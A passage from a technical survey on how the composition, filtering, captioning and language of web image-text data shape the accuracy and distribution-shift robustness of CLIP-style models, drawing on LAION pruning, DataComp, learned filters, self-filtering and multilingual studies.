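This correlation doesn't establish that the similar pictures cause the higher accuracy, since familiar objects drawn in a typical way may be both easier to recognise and more common online. To find out, they removed the similar pictures and trained again:

1. Remove duplicates within LAION-400M, which leaves about 200 million pairs, and add ImageNet's training images with simple captions.
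2. Define the similarity s(t, x) of two images as the cosine similarity of their embeddings in an existing CLIP model.
3. For each test image t, find the most similar ImageNet training image and record its similarity, g(t).
4. Delete every LAION image x for which s(t, x) > g(t) for at least one test image t.
5. Train a new CLIP model on the remaining pairs.

After step 4, no test image has a closer match in the training data than it already had in ImageNet.

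| Test set used for pruning | Pairs removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Six sets together | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The six test sets are the original ImageNet test set and the usual five with distribution shifts. Pruning against any one of the other four removed fewer than 400,000 image-text pairs and changed accuracy on that set by less than half a percentage point.

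Removing close matches to the test images from the training data lowered the model's ImageNet-Sketch accuracy by 5.4 points, a small loss compared with its advantage over ordinary classifiers. The trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% on sketches for a model that scores 68.3% on ImageNet, but the pruned model scored 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a minor part of CLIP's performance, and that LAION's scale and diversity help the model learn more general features.

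The similar images were better training data for some purposes than for others. In a cruder version of the experiment, the researchers removed up to 150 million LAION images in order of similarity to a test set. Accuracy on the ImageNet tests fell much faster than with random removal, but accuracy on two sets of digit images sometimes rose.

The more careful procedure equalises how close the nearest training image is, but not how many images are almost as close, which limits what its result can show. After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, 8.9 million LAION images were still at more than 90% of the permitted similarity to some test sketch, compared with 131,000 ImageNet images. A drawing of a spaniel might be deleted because it resembled a test sketch of a spaniel, while millions of other drawings stayed. The researchers acknowledged that sketches of other animals and objects remained, and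 left open whether CLIP could combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise sketches of dogs.

### Removing a whole style

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, removed the style itself. They first had to decide what counts as a rendition, which is difficult for a tattoo on a visible arm or a photograph with a cartoon pasted onto it. They based the decision on texture. A picture that preserved fine texture counted as natural, even if it was blurry or had a watermark, while one with flat or simplified textures counted as a rendition. Mixed cases and images consisting mainly of text were labelled "ambiguous".

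One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images in this way. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93%. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set the confidence threshold so that 98% of the accepted validation images were classified correctly. At that threshold the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions. The team used them to build LAION-Natural, with 57 million pairs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. Almost 64% of the deduplicated LAION was in neither dataset.

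The test sets also needed sorting. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 859 were renditions, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. Removing images that were not clearly renditions lowered the photograph-trained model's average accuracy on the rendition sets from 22.0% to 17.8%, but hardly changed the accuracy of models trained on many renditions. The original test sets had therefore made the photograph-trained model look better at recognising renditions than it was.

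On most of the cleaned rendition sets, models trained on LAION-Natural were only about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. On the cleaned photographic sets, the ratio was around one or higher. Both ratios stayed much the same from 4 million to 57 million pairs, so collecting more photographs did not close the gap on renditions.

LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition probably also differ in which objects they show, because the team controlled only for style. Missing objects are unlikely to explain the whole loss, since they should also have lowered accuracy on photographs. LAION-Natural must still contain some images that aren't photographs. Training on these would tend to raise accuracy on renditions, so removing them would probably widen the gap.

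On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the photograph-trained models still had about as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Drawings in the training data therefore can't be the reason web-trained models handle unusual viewpoints better. Web photographs may cover those viewpoints just as web drawings cover ImageNet-R, but neither experiment tested this by removing all unusual viewpoints from the training data.

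### Why the two results differ

The two experiments reached different results because they removed different images. One found that CLIP stayed far above the ImageNet trend after close matches to the test images were removed, while the other found that it lost most of its advantage on renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their style classifiers on the dataset pruned against all six test sets, at least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. About 12 million of the original 16 million clear renditions had survived.

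Twelve million renditions are probably more than enough. A random LAION sample of 57 million pairs contains roughly 4.5 million clear renditions, and the model trained on it scored 39.6% on the cleaned rendition sets. A model trained on a dataset of the same size with 13 million renditions scored only slightly higher, at 40.8%. The random sample also had many ambiguous images, some of which may have helped. Still, removing a quarter of the renditions should have little effect if the rest cover the style well.

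For this explanation to hold, the model must recognise a sketched object after seeing sketches only of other objects. Kempf and colleagues call this compositional generalisation and suggest that it could explain why the pruned models did so well. Their own experiments tested this idea by varying the training data, using far smaller datasets. The table repeats results already described and adds the accuracy of a model also trained on sketches of the tested classes.

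| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of unrelated objects | 36.9% |
| Photographs and other styles, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Other styles and sketches of unrelated objects together recovered about 70% of the difference between the first and last rows. Pruned LAION most resembles the third row, since it kept many drawings but lost those closest to the test images. Its drop in performance was smaller, perhaps because the pruning also left many sketches of the tested classes. Kempf and colleagues say ruling out other causes would need further analysis.

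Their results for very simple doodles show that this kind of transfer can fail. Their CLIP model classified 50.7% of doodles correctly after training on doodles of the same classes, but only 1.7% after training on doodles of other classes. The model had evidently learned something about doodles that it couldn't apply to new objects.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of them named the style, which might have taught the model to group doodles together instead of placing a doodle of a dog near other pictures of dogs. Captions that didn't mention style brought the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%. They then looked inside the image encoder and found that doodles shared fewer important neurons with other styles than those styles shared with one another. They concluded that transfer requires shared processing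 in the intermediate layers. Their explanation fits the failure, though doodles look so unlike other pictures that one might expect some separation anyway.

Including a style in the training data is therefore not always enough. The data must also include the tested objects in that style, or examples similar enough to other styles for the model to connect them.

### How many drawings are enough

The best mixture Mayilvahanan and colleagues found had one to three photographs per rendition, according to the paper's text, but its figure caption conflicts with this. By their less strict estimate, LAION has about four photographs per rendition, so a random sample comes close to that range.

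In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of photographs fixed and gradually added renditions. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs seem to teach features that also help with drawings, such as the shape of a teapot, and a small number of drawings then lets the model use those features. But adding a few renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photographs did.

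Adding renditions to a fixed set of photographs slightly raised accuracy on photographic tests, with quickly diminishing returns. Replacing photographs with renditions slightly lowered that accuracy. A developer who can add renditions without discarding photographs may therefore improve accuracy on both kinds of image.

Mixing photographs and renditions diluted effective robustness, as mixing sources did for Nguyen and colleagues, but it also raised accuracy a great deal because the two styles supply different things. The sources that Nguyen and colleagues mixed each already covered several styles. Adding YFCC to LAION, for example, adds photographs, which LAION already has, and probably lowers the share of renditions.

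Coverage may also explain why effective robustness fell when Nguyen and colleagues added all their YFCC pairs without discarding any from LAION. Suppose the extra pairs raise a model's ImageNet accuracy from 40% to 46% and its accuracy on renditions from 45% to 47%. If the baseline predicts a 5-point increase on renditions for a 6-point gain on ImageNet, effective robustness falls by 3 points, even though the model improves on both. Nguyen and colleagues didn't count the renditions in each source, so this explanation remains untested.

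When building a dataset, adding kinds of pictures that the existing data lacks matters more than increasing the number of sources. A second photo-sharing site adds little coverage if the first already has similar photographs, while a small collection of drawings could add much more, even if it would make a bad training set by itself.

### Whether exposure to sketches rules out robustness

A model trained on millions of sketches can classify new ones, but researchers disagree about whether to call this robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. ImageNet-Sketch was meant to test whether a model could handle a style it had never encountered, but a model trained on LAION has already seen sketches.

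*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, 2024) divides each shifted set into images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet and images that lie outside it. The split shows how unfamiliar these tests are to a model trained on ImageNet.

| Test set | Resembles ImageNet | Outside ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
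| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

An ImageNet model has to go beyond its training data for almost every sketch. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is inexact, because most of ImageNet-V2 also falls outside it, even though those images are hard to tell by eye from the ones inside. In ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the images inside the boundary look more realistic. A similar division based on LAION would presumably count many more sketches as familiar.

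The other side can point out that Nguyen and colleagues define robustness without reference to the training data. On their definition, a model is robust if it keeps its accuracy when sketches replace photographs. Someone who needs to sort sketches benefits from that ability however the model acquired it. Exposure to sketches also doesn't make the task trivial, because the model still has to recognise ones it hasn't seen, and the models trained on pruned data did so without the closest matches. People have seen many drawings too, and we still accept that they can recognise drawings reliably.

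Both uses are defensible, but they support different predictions. A LAION-trained model's score on ImageNet-Sketch is better evidence of how it will perform on other ordinary sketches than on thermal images or anything else that is rare in web data. Researchers who report robustness to sketches should therefore also report whether the training data contained sketches, and of which objects. Multi-ID effective robustness addresses the same problem by adjusting the baseline, but it can't replace this information.

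### Styles that web data lacks

If web collections already include most visual styles, testing a model on an unfamiliar one requires either unusual images or restricted training data. LAION-C uses unusual images, but its artificial distortions can't test whether a model can recognise an object depicted in a new way.

A traditional aim of domain generalization is to make a model's features the same whatever the style of the image, so that a photograph and a sketch of a dog look alike to the classifier. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that imposing this on CLIP during fine-tuning could destroy useful knowledge from its varied training data. It instead proposes keeping the information about style but separating it from the information used for classification. Even so, its results suggest that data CLIP has never encountered will need different fine-tuning methods from those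 that work on familiar styles.

Restricting the training data gives a clearer test, because researchers then know what the model was trained on. Kempf and colleagues did this for sketches, as described above, and for other styles. A model trained on several styles but no clip art reached 27.4% on clip art, compared with 36.6% for one also trained on clip art of the tested classes. Training on diverse styles gave the model some ability to handle an unfamiliar one, but less than direct exposure did, and it failed on doodles.

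These experiments used base datasets of about 0.5 million to 10 million pairs, so they don't show how large the gap would be with LAION's variety. Kempf and colleagues propose starting from LAION-Natural and sorting LAION's other images into individual styles instead of a single rendition category. Researchers could then leave out one style at a time from a much larger training set, but the team lacked the computing power to try this.

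## Filters learned from data, and rewritten captions

DataComp's best filters depended on CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on private data for a different purpose. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) instead trained models specifically to filter data. Other researchers let a model filter its own training data, had an AI agent design the filter, or kept the images and replaced their captions. All used DataComp's pools, so their results are comparable with those of Gadre and colleagues.

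### Training a model to filter

A data filtering network is a neural network that scores each image-text pair separately. Fang and colleagues, a team that only partly overlaps with the one that traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution, mainly used small CLIP models:

1. Train the filter on a set of clean pairs.
2. Score every pair in the pool by the similarity of its image and caption, and keep the highest-scoring pairs.
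3. Train a new model on the selection.

They judged a filter by the accuracy of the model from step 3. When they filtered DataComp's medium pool with a range of CLIP models, a model's ImageNet accuracy didn't predict how well it filtered. One model was about 30% less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet but worked just as well as a filter.

How well a filter worked depended on how clean its own training data was. Fang and colleagues took 10 million pairs from CC-12M, gradually replaced them with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl, and trained a filter on each version. The filters' ImageNet accuracy fell steadily as the unfiltered share grew. But even a small unfiltered share made them worse at filtering, and the data they selected was then only slightly better than the unfiltered pool.

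A possible reason is that classifying and filtering use similarity scores differently. A classifier compares one image with many texts, so it doesn't matter if the model gives that image high scores in general. A filter compares scores across images. Suppose the training data contains thousands of grey placeholder pictures with the caption "Image Not Found". The model will learn to give such pairs a high score and, when used as a filter, will select more of them. Its ImageNet accuracy won't suffer, because ImageNet has no such class. The theory of Pareek and colleagues excludes this kind of error because it assumes that mismatched captions are random.

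Filters that compared images with captions also worked better than filters that judged images alone. Fang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish ImageNet or CC-12M pictures from those in Common Crawl. The best of these classifiers gave 26.6% accuracy on ImageNet at the medium scale, compared with 28.9% for a CLIP filter trained on CC-12M. Filtering with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gave 28.5%, although its training set was more than thirty times as large as CC-12M.

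The best filter in "Data Filtering Networks" is a ViT-B/32 that started from OpenAI's weights, was trained on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, and was then fine-tuned on the training sets of ImageNet and two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k. Using it to keep the top 15% of the xlarge pool gave a dataset of about 1.9 billion pairs, called DFN-2B. The paper also describes a filter trained only on public data, namely CC-12M, CC3M and 15 million Shutterstock pairs.

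Fang and colleagues report accuracies but did not measure effective robustness. The last column gives a rough estimate of it, based on the same lines through unfiltered DataComp models that were used for DataComp's own filters.

| Scale | Filter | ImageNet | Shifted average | Difference from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | OpenAI's ViT-B/32 | 28.5% | 24.0% | +0.3 |
| Medium | Trained on public data | 30.7% | 25.3% | −0.1 |
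| Medium | DataComp's combined filter | 29.7% | 23.9% | −0.7 |
| Medium | Best learned filter | 37.1% | 29.8% | −0.7 |
| Large | OpenAI's ViT-B/32 | 57.8% | 46.6% | −1.1 |
| Large | Trained on public data | 59.1% | 48.1% | −0.7 |
| Large | DataComp's combined filter | 63.1% | 50.8% | −1.6 |
| Large | Best learned filter | 67.8% | 54.0% | −2.8 |
| Xlarge | DataComp's combined filter | 79.2% | 67.9% | −0.6 |
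| Xlarge | Learned filter without OpenAI's weights | 80.5% | 66.5% | −3.4 |
| Xlarge | Best learned filter | 81.4% | 68.8% | −2.2 |

The best learned filter gave the highest accuracy on both measures at every scale. At the medium scale, it gave about the same accuracy as training on the unfiltered pool for ten times as long. But accuracy under shift improved less than the improvement on ImageNet would predict, especially at the two larger scales.

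At the xlarge scale, the model trained on data from the filter built without OpenAI's weights scored 1.3 points higher on ImageNet than the model trained on data from DataComp's combined filter, but 1.4 points lower on the shifted sets. Both models had the same encoder and training budget.

### ImageNet in the filter or in the training data

Fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet probably caused much of the shortfall. Fang and colleagues measured its effect at the large scale and published a separate score for each of the five usual shifted test sets. They compared a filter without fine-tuning, the same filter fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the filter without fine-tuning but with ImageNet's images added to the final model's training data.

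| Test set | Original filter | Filter fine-tuned on ImageNet | Original filter, ImageNet added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.4% | 67.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 54.7% | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| ObjectNet | 51.1% | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 51.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.4% | 74.3% | 70.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 25.7% | 28.4% | 27.2% |

Training directly on ImageNet raised accuracy mainly on ImageNet and its close imitation, ImageNet-V2, and lowered it on renditions. Fine-tuning the filter raised accuracy on every test. Fang and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning keeps the robustness that comes from a diverse pool.

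Fine-tuning the filter improved raw accuracy but lowered effective robustness. On the logit scale, the gains on ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were only about two-fifths of the gain on ImageNet. The average over the six test sets was 1.0 point below the large-scale line before fine-tuning and 2.8 points below it afterwards. A loss of drawings could by itself explain the similar shortfall from DataComp's image clustering, but it can't fully explain this one, because accuracy on ObjectNet's photographs improved no more than accuracy on the sketches. The fine-tuned filter is still the better choice for a developer, since it gave a better model on all six tests.

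Fang and colleagues also asked whether the 357 million clean pairs were more useful for training the filter or the final model. At the xlarge scale, training on all the clean pairs plus a selection made with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gave 77.4% on ImageNet and 65.4% on the shifted sets. DFN-2B alone gave 81.4% and 68.8%. Adding the clean pairs to DFN-2B barely changed the results, to 81.3% and 69.1%. Fine-tuning explains only part of the filter's advantage, because with a smaller encoder, a learned filter without fine-tuning also beat the clean pairs, by 2.3 points on ImageNet and 2.7 under shift.

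Adding outside sources helped noticeably when Gadre and colleagues combined them with a pool filtered by CLIP score alone, but the benefit may shrink as the filter improves. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a version of the benchmark for language models, reports that mixing other common sources into a strictly filtered web crawl did not improve general performance. In a smaller test, the extra sources lowered performance even after the researchers cleaned them with the same filter.

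### A model that filters its own training data

A filter trained on outside data can pass on knowledge from that data through its selections, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from selection itself. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, avoided this by starting with an untrained CLIP model and no outside data. Their method, called Self-Filtering, alternates between training and selection:

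1. Train the model on the whole noisy dataset, for about as many samples as the dataset has pairs.
2. Score every pair with the current model and mark the top 30%.
3. Draw a new training set in which a marked pair is twice as likely to appear as an unmarked one.
4. Continue training the same model on this mixture, then return to step 2.

If the model marks a fraction p of the pairs, they supply 2p/(1 + p) of the training samples, or 46% when p is 0.3. The other pairs stay in the dataset, which keeps it diverse and lets the model correct early mistakes. An unusual drawing with an accurate caption might score badly in the first round and well in the fourth. Without the other pairs, the model could train only on pairs that confirm what it has already learned.

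Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the method on the 11.5 million pairs in DataComp's small pool that were still online. They used eight times the benchmark's usual training budget and averaged the results over three runs. The standard deviations for the results below were at most 0.3 points.

| Training data | ImageNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| OpenAI's top 30% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
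| All pairs, with OpenAI's top 30% counted twice | 9.8% | 9.1% |
| Self-Filtering | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| New model trained on the final Self-Filtering mixture | 9.9% | 9.3% |

The final mixture was as good as one selected with OpenAI's much more capable ViT-L/14. A new model trained on the final mixture from the start did slightly better than the model that had produced it, so the gain comes from the selected data, not the order in which the model received it.

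Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not measure effective robustness. All five models are within 0.3 points of the prediction from DataComp's medium-scale line, which is based on the same encoder. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, and the models are too weak for the line to be reliable.

OpenAI's selection probably did so badly alone because the model trained on each pair about 30 times. In the mixture, it trained on each selected pair about 14 times and on each of the others about 7 times. With the usual training budget, however, OpenAI's selection did better than all pairs, averaging 15.8% over DataComp's 38 tasks compared with 13.5%.

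The mixture's advantage here is in accuracy, not effective robustness, so it doesn't conflict with the dilution experiments. The researchers address the apparent conflict differently, pointing out that their selected pairs are a subset of the whole dataset, not a separate source.

Self-Filtering is harder to reconcile with the finding that a little unfiltered data ruins a filter. In a separate test, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a series of new models, each on the 30% of the data that the previous model ranked highest. Average accuracy over the 38 tasks rose from 13.5% to 14.6%, 15.4% and 15.6%. The first filter had trained only on unfiltered data, yet filtering with it gave about half the improvement that filtering with OpenAI's model did. Fang and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy on a pool ten times larger, so the "slightly better" result they reported could still be compatible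 with a gain of this size. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also found that filtering and accuracy improved together over a single training run, which is compatible with the lack of correlation between models trained on different data.

One model trained on all pairs for as long as the four models combined reached 18.4%, better than any of the four. This is why Self-Filtering continues with the same model instead of restarting. The comparisons include the samples used to train the filter but not the computation needed to score the pairs. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the method only at the small and medium scales, so it is unknown whether it would still match a filter like DFN-2B's on billions of pairs.

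The trained filter also worked on 12.8 million new pairs. A model trained on the mixture it selected scored 8.6% on ImageNet and 8.2% on the shifted sets, compared with 8.1% and 7.8% for a mixture selected by OpenAI's model, and 7.4% and 7.1% for all the new pairs.

### Filters designed by an AI agent

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, had Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, design data filters in place of a researcher. The agent had ten attempts at filtering DataComp's small pool. In each attempt it wrote a filter, submitted its selection for training, received the test scores and revised its approach.

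Training on the agent's selections gave an average of 16.6% over the 38 tasks, compared with 14.7% for the top 30% by CLIP score and 13.4% for the full pool. Two selection methods developed for language-model data did no better than the full pool. The comparison uses only the 38-task average, so it doesn't show accuracy under shift or effective robustness.

The 1.9-point gain is several times the variation between runs, but Kang and colleagues judged the agent on the same tests whose scores it had received as feedback. Over ten rounds, the agent could have adapted its filter to those tests. In their main experiments, on data for generative vision-language models, agents without further guidance mostly adjusted the proportions of the sources and rarely tried a new type of strategy. The best single result came from an agent that had to adapt a published method in every attempt.

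### Replacing captions instead of discarding pairs

Filters discard a good picture if its caption is poor. In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) kept more of the pictures by writing new captions with BLIP2, a model that describes images. For a photograph captioned "image8.JPG", BLIP2 produced "a large crowd of kids perform during a dance show". Generated captions can contain invented details. BLIP2's caption for a house with a swimming pool gave a different street address from the one in the original caption.

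Combining original and synthetic captions is a form of mixing in which the images can stay the same and only the text comes from two sources. The most accurate mixture on ImageNet at the medium scale worked as follows:

1. Keep the original captions of the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores.
2. Generate new captions for the other images.
3. Add those images only if their new captions reach the same CLIP-score threshold.

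This produced 84 million usable pairs, compared with 38 million from filtering the original captions. Retrieval in the table is the average success rate at matching images and captions in COCO and Flickr30k.

| Captions, medium scale | Pairs | ImageNet | 38-task average | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all | 128 million | 17.6% | 25.8% | 13.2% |
| Original, top 30% | 38 million | 27.3% | 32.8% | 19.7% |
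| Synthetic, all | 128 million | 28.1% | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| Synthetic, top 50% | 64 million | 30.2% | 37.0% | 40.1% |
| Original top 30%, synthetic for the rest | 128 million | 29.7% | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| The same, with synthetic captions filtered | 84 million | 31.7% | 36.8% | 38.0% |

Replacing every caption in the pool with a synthetic one raised ImageNet accuracy by 10.5 points with the same images. The gain for retrieval was larger, but BLIP2's training data included COCO, which may have helped on the COCO half of the retrieval test. The filtered mixture did best on ImageNet, while synthetic captions alone did best on retrieval.

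Nguyen and colleagues also tried synthetic captions on the 38 million images whose original captions had the highest CLIP scores. Replacing these captions lowered ImageNet accuracy from 27.3% to 26.1%, although it raised the 38-task average from 32.8% to 34.6%. For classification, then, rewriting helps mainly where the original caption is poor. BLIP2's captions fit their images better on average but are less varied overall, and good original captions supply some of the missing variety.

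Nguyen and colleagues trained one model on filtered original captions, which reached 27.3% on ImageNet, and another on filtered synthetic captions, which reached 27.5%. Because these accuracies are nearly equal, any difference between the models under shift is a difference in effective robustness, which the paper did not calculate. It describes the gains from synthetic captions on the shifted sets as "minor" but gives no average accuracy for those sets. The captions may not be the only cause of the gains, because each filter selected its own top 30% of images. The gains are in the same direction as the high effective robustness of LAION-COCO, which also has synthetic captions.

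As with filters, a captioning model's score on its own task did not reliably predict how useful its captions were for training CLIP. Fine-tuning BLIP2 on COCO raised its score on a standard captioning benchmark from 80.6 to 119.7. CLIP models trained on the resulting captions became better at retrieval on Flickr30k, but their ImageNet accuracy fell from 28.1% to 22.7%. The fine-tuned model's captions were also more repetitive. A sample of a million contained 2.0 million distinct three-word sequences, compared with 2.7 million before fine-tuning.

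The advantage for classification shrank as the pool grew. At the large scale, ImageNet accuracy was 52.6% with filtered synthetic captions, 57.8% with filtered original captions, and 59.8% with the mixture. Restricting the mixture to images similar to ImageNet's raised the mixture's accuracy to 64.3%, only 1.2 points above DataComp's combined filter. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that generated captions gain variety more slowly than original ones as a dataset grows, and that the choice of images matters more at larger scales.

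The benefit for retrieval remained large at every scale. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) also reports significantly better retrieval at DataComp's medium scale after filtering with a vision-language model trained to judge quality. However, generating new captions for the large pool took 4,740 GPU-hours, about five times as long as training a CLIP model on it.

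### Mixing data for models that generate text

Vision-language models that answer in text train on more kinds of data than CLIP does. *DataComp-VLM* (Farina et al., 2026) extends DataComp's approach to these models. Its 160 datasets total 6 trillion tokens and cover image-caption pairs, documents that combine text and images, text alone, and instructions with answers. Participants can choose how to filter, mix, format and sample the data. The models have 1 to 8 billion parameters and train on 6.25 to 200 billion tokens.

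The main finding of DataComp-VLM is that mixing, rather than filtering, significantly improves performance at scale. This does not contradict the results for CLIP, because DataComp's filtering track offers only one kind of data, while DataComp-VLM offers several. Even the largest budget in DataComp-VLM covers only about 3% of the tokens, so the proportions determine how much of each kind the model gets. Filtering out bad captions does not add instructions or longer documents. If many of the 160 datasets were already clean, as LAION was on release, further filtering would also have less to remove.

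Other work on these models treats mixing as a separate problem from filtering. *MaD-Mix* assumes that developers have already filtered the datasets, then sets their proportions. *DecoupleMix* (2026) criticises open-source developers for relying too much on quality filtering without systematically assessing difficulty and diversity. It scores each dataset as a whole, which keeps the search for a mixture manageable with hundreds of sources.

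These findings don't directly concern robustness to distribution shift. Benchmarks for generative models usually consist of questions about images and cover many skills, such as reading text in pictures or solving problems with diagrams. A new mixture can raise the average score by teaching a missing skill, even if the model gets no better at recognising objects in sketches. That average doesn't measure effective robustness, which requires comparing performance on the same questions about ordinary and shifted images.

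## What English-only filtering removes

Restricting a dataset to English captions is another way of choosing a data source. Common Crawl may contain photographs of stoves from a Turkish shop and a British shop, but an English-only filter discards the Turkish one. DataComp's basic filter and LAION-2B use such a rule, and OpenAI trained CLIP on English text.

A filter can favour English even without a language rule. A CLIP model trained on English captions can't reliably match Japanese captions to images, so it may give a low score to a photograph of a pheasant correctly captioned "kiji" in Japanese. Gadre and colleagues found that the share of English pairs in DataComp's pool rises with CLIP score.

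Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, measured how much English-only filtering removes from DataComp's medium pool of 128 million pairs. About a third of the captions were in English, roughly 40 million judging by the sizes of the paper's English subsets, so an English-only filter discards about two-thirds of the pool regardless of quality. They then kept the top 20% of the whole pool using a learned filter that Fang, Jose and colleagues had trained on public data. Of the selected captions, 58% were in English. About 37% of the English pairs passed this filter, compared with 12% of the others.

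These shares are approximate because the language detector makes mistakes. For example, it classified "PURPLE AZALEAS UP CLOSE" as Cantonese. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44% of captions in a different web collection were in English.

### Tests across countries and incomes

ImageNet is a poor test of what this filtering removes. According to earlier work that Nguyen and colleagues cite, 53% of its images come from the United States and Great Britain. The designers of its shifted versions did not set out to cover more countries or incomes either. Two other datasets do cover them:

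- Dollar Street has 38,479 photographs of household items from homes in 63 countries, labelled with each household's monthly income.
- GeoDE has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, which people in six world regions took for the dataset.

Gadre and colleagues found that DataComp models with higher average accuracy tended to have a larger accuracy gap for low-income households on Dollar Street, but there was no such trend on GeoDE. A developer who chose the filter with the best average accuracy could therefore widen an income gap without noticing it in a comparison of regions. GeoDE may miss the problem because its contributors needed a camera and internet access, so it probably includes few of the poorest homes.

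### Translating the pool before filtering

To find out whether non-English pairs are useful for English tests, Nguyen and colleagues removed the language difference before filtering:

1. Translate all 128 million captions into English with NLLB (No Language Left Behind), a translation model that covers 200 languages.
2. Score each image against its translated caption with the same learned filter.
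3. Keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a ViT-B/32 model on them for DataComp's usual 128 million samples.

The table shows the main results. GeoDE accuracy is for each model's worst region, and the last column compares the average on the six shifted ImageNet sets with the medium-scale line for unfiltered data.

| Training captions | Pairs | ImageNet | Shifted average | GeoDE, worst region | Difference from the line |
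|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, top 40% | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 23.6% | 66.6% | +0.1 |
| Original, top 20% | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 26.0% | 68.8% | −0.1 |
| The same images, with translated captions | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 25.2% | 66.8% | 0.0 |
| Translated before filtering, top 20% | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 27.5% | 70.9% | +0.4 |
| Both top-20% selections | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 28.0% | 72.5% | +0.3 |

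Translating the captions of images that the filter had already selected lowered every score. Machine translation adds errors, such as turning a Romanian advertisement for a double bed ("matrimonial") into one for a "married" bedroom floor. Translation helped only when the filter used the translated captions to choose the image-text pairs. The non-English share of the selection then rose from 42% to 57%, and about a third of the images changed.

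On the ImageNet variants, these selections mostly moved the models along the existing trend, but translation had a larger effect on GeoDE. A model trained on the top 30% of translated pairs scored 31.1% on ImageNet, slightly less than the 31.6% for the top 20% of original pairs. Its average on the shifted sets was only 0.5 points higher, but its accuracy on GeoDE's worst region was 3.0 points higher. Translating pairs before filtering therefore improved geographic coverage more than ImageNet accuracy or the usual shifted sets would suggest.

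When Nguyen and colleagues compared the top 30% of each kind, GeoDE accuracy rose by 4.2 points on average. All six regions improved. Africa gained the most, from 66.3% to 71.8%, followed by Europe. The gain depends on the threshold, since the worst region improved by only 2.1 points when they kept the top 20%. Dollar Street accuracy also rose in every income group.

The gain for Africa is surprising because few of the selected captions were in African languages. But caption language is only a rough guide to where a photograph was taken, since African pictures can have French or Portuguese captions. Kitchens in other parts of the world may also look more like African kitchens than American kitchens do.

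With ten times more training, the advantage of using only translated captions almost disappeared on ImageNet, where the best translated selection reached 42.7% and the best original one reached 42.3%. On GeoDE's worst region, the translated selection still led, 77.1% to 75.1%. Using both selections gave 45.6% on ImageNet and 77.6% on GeoDE's worst region.

The improvement doesn't extend to every ability. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested the translated-caption model on kinds of reasoning that captions rarely describe, and the model did worse than one of the same size trained on LAION's English captions. The paper takes this as evidence that speakers of all languages leave such information out of captions. But LAION is also much larger than the medium pool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

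### The cost of English-only training

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested language filtering with much more training. It used SigLIP, a variant of CLIP whose loss judges each image-text combination separately as a match or a mismatch. Each model was trained on 10 billion samples from WebLI, Google's private web collection. One group of models was trained on English pairs only, another on pairs in all languages, and a third on the same multilingual pairs with captions translated into English. The landmark test has 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. Each figure is an average over three models.

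| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |

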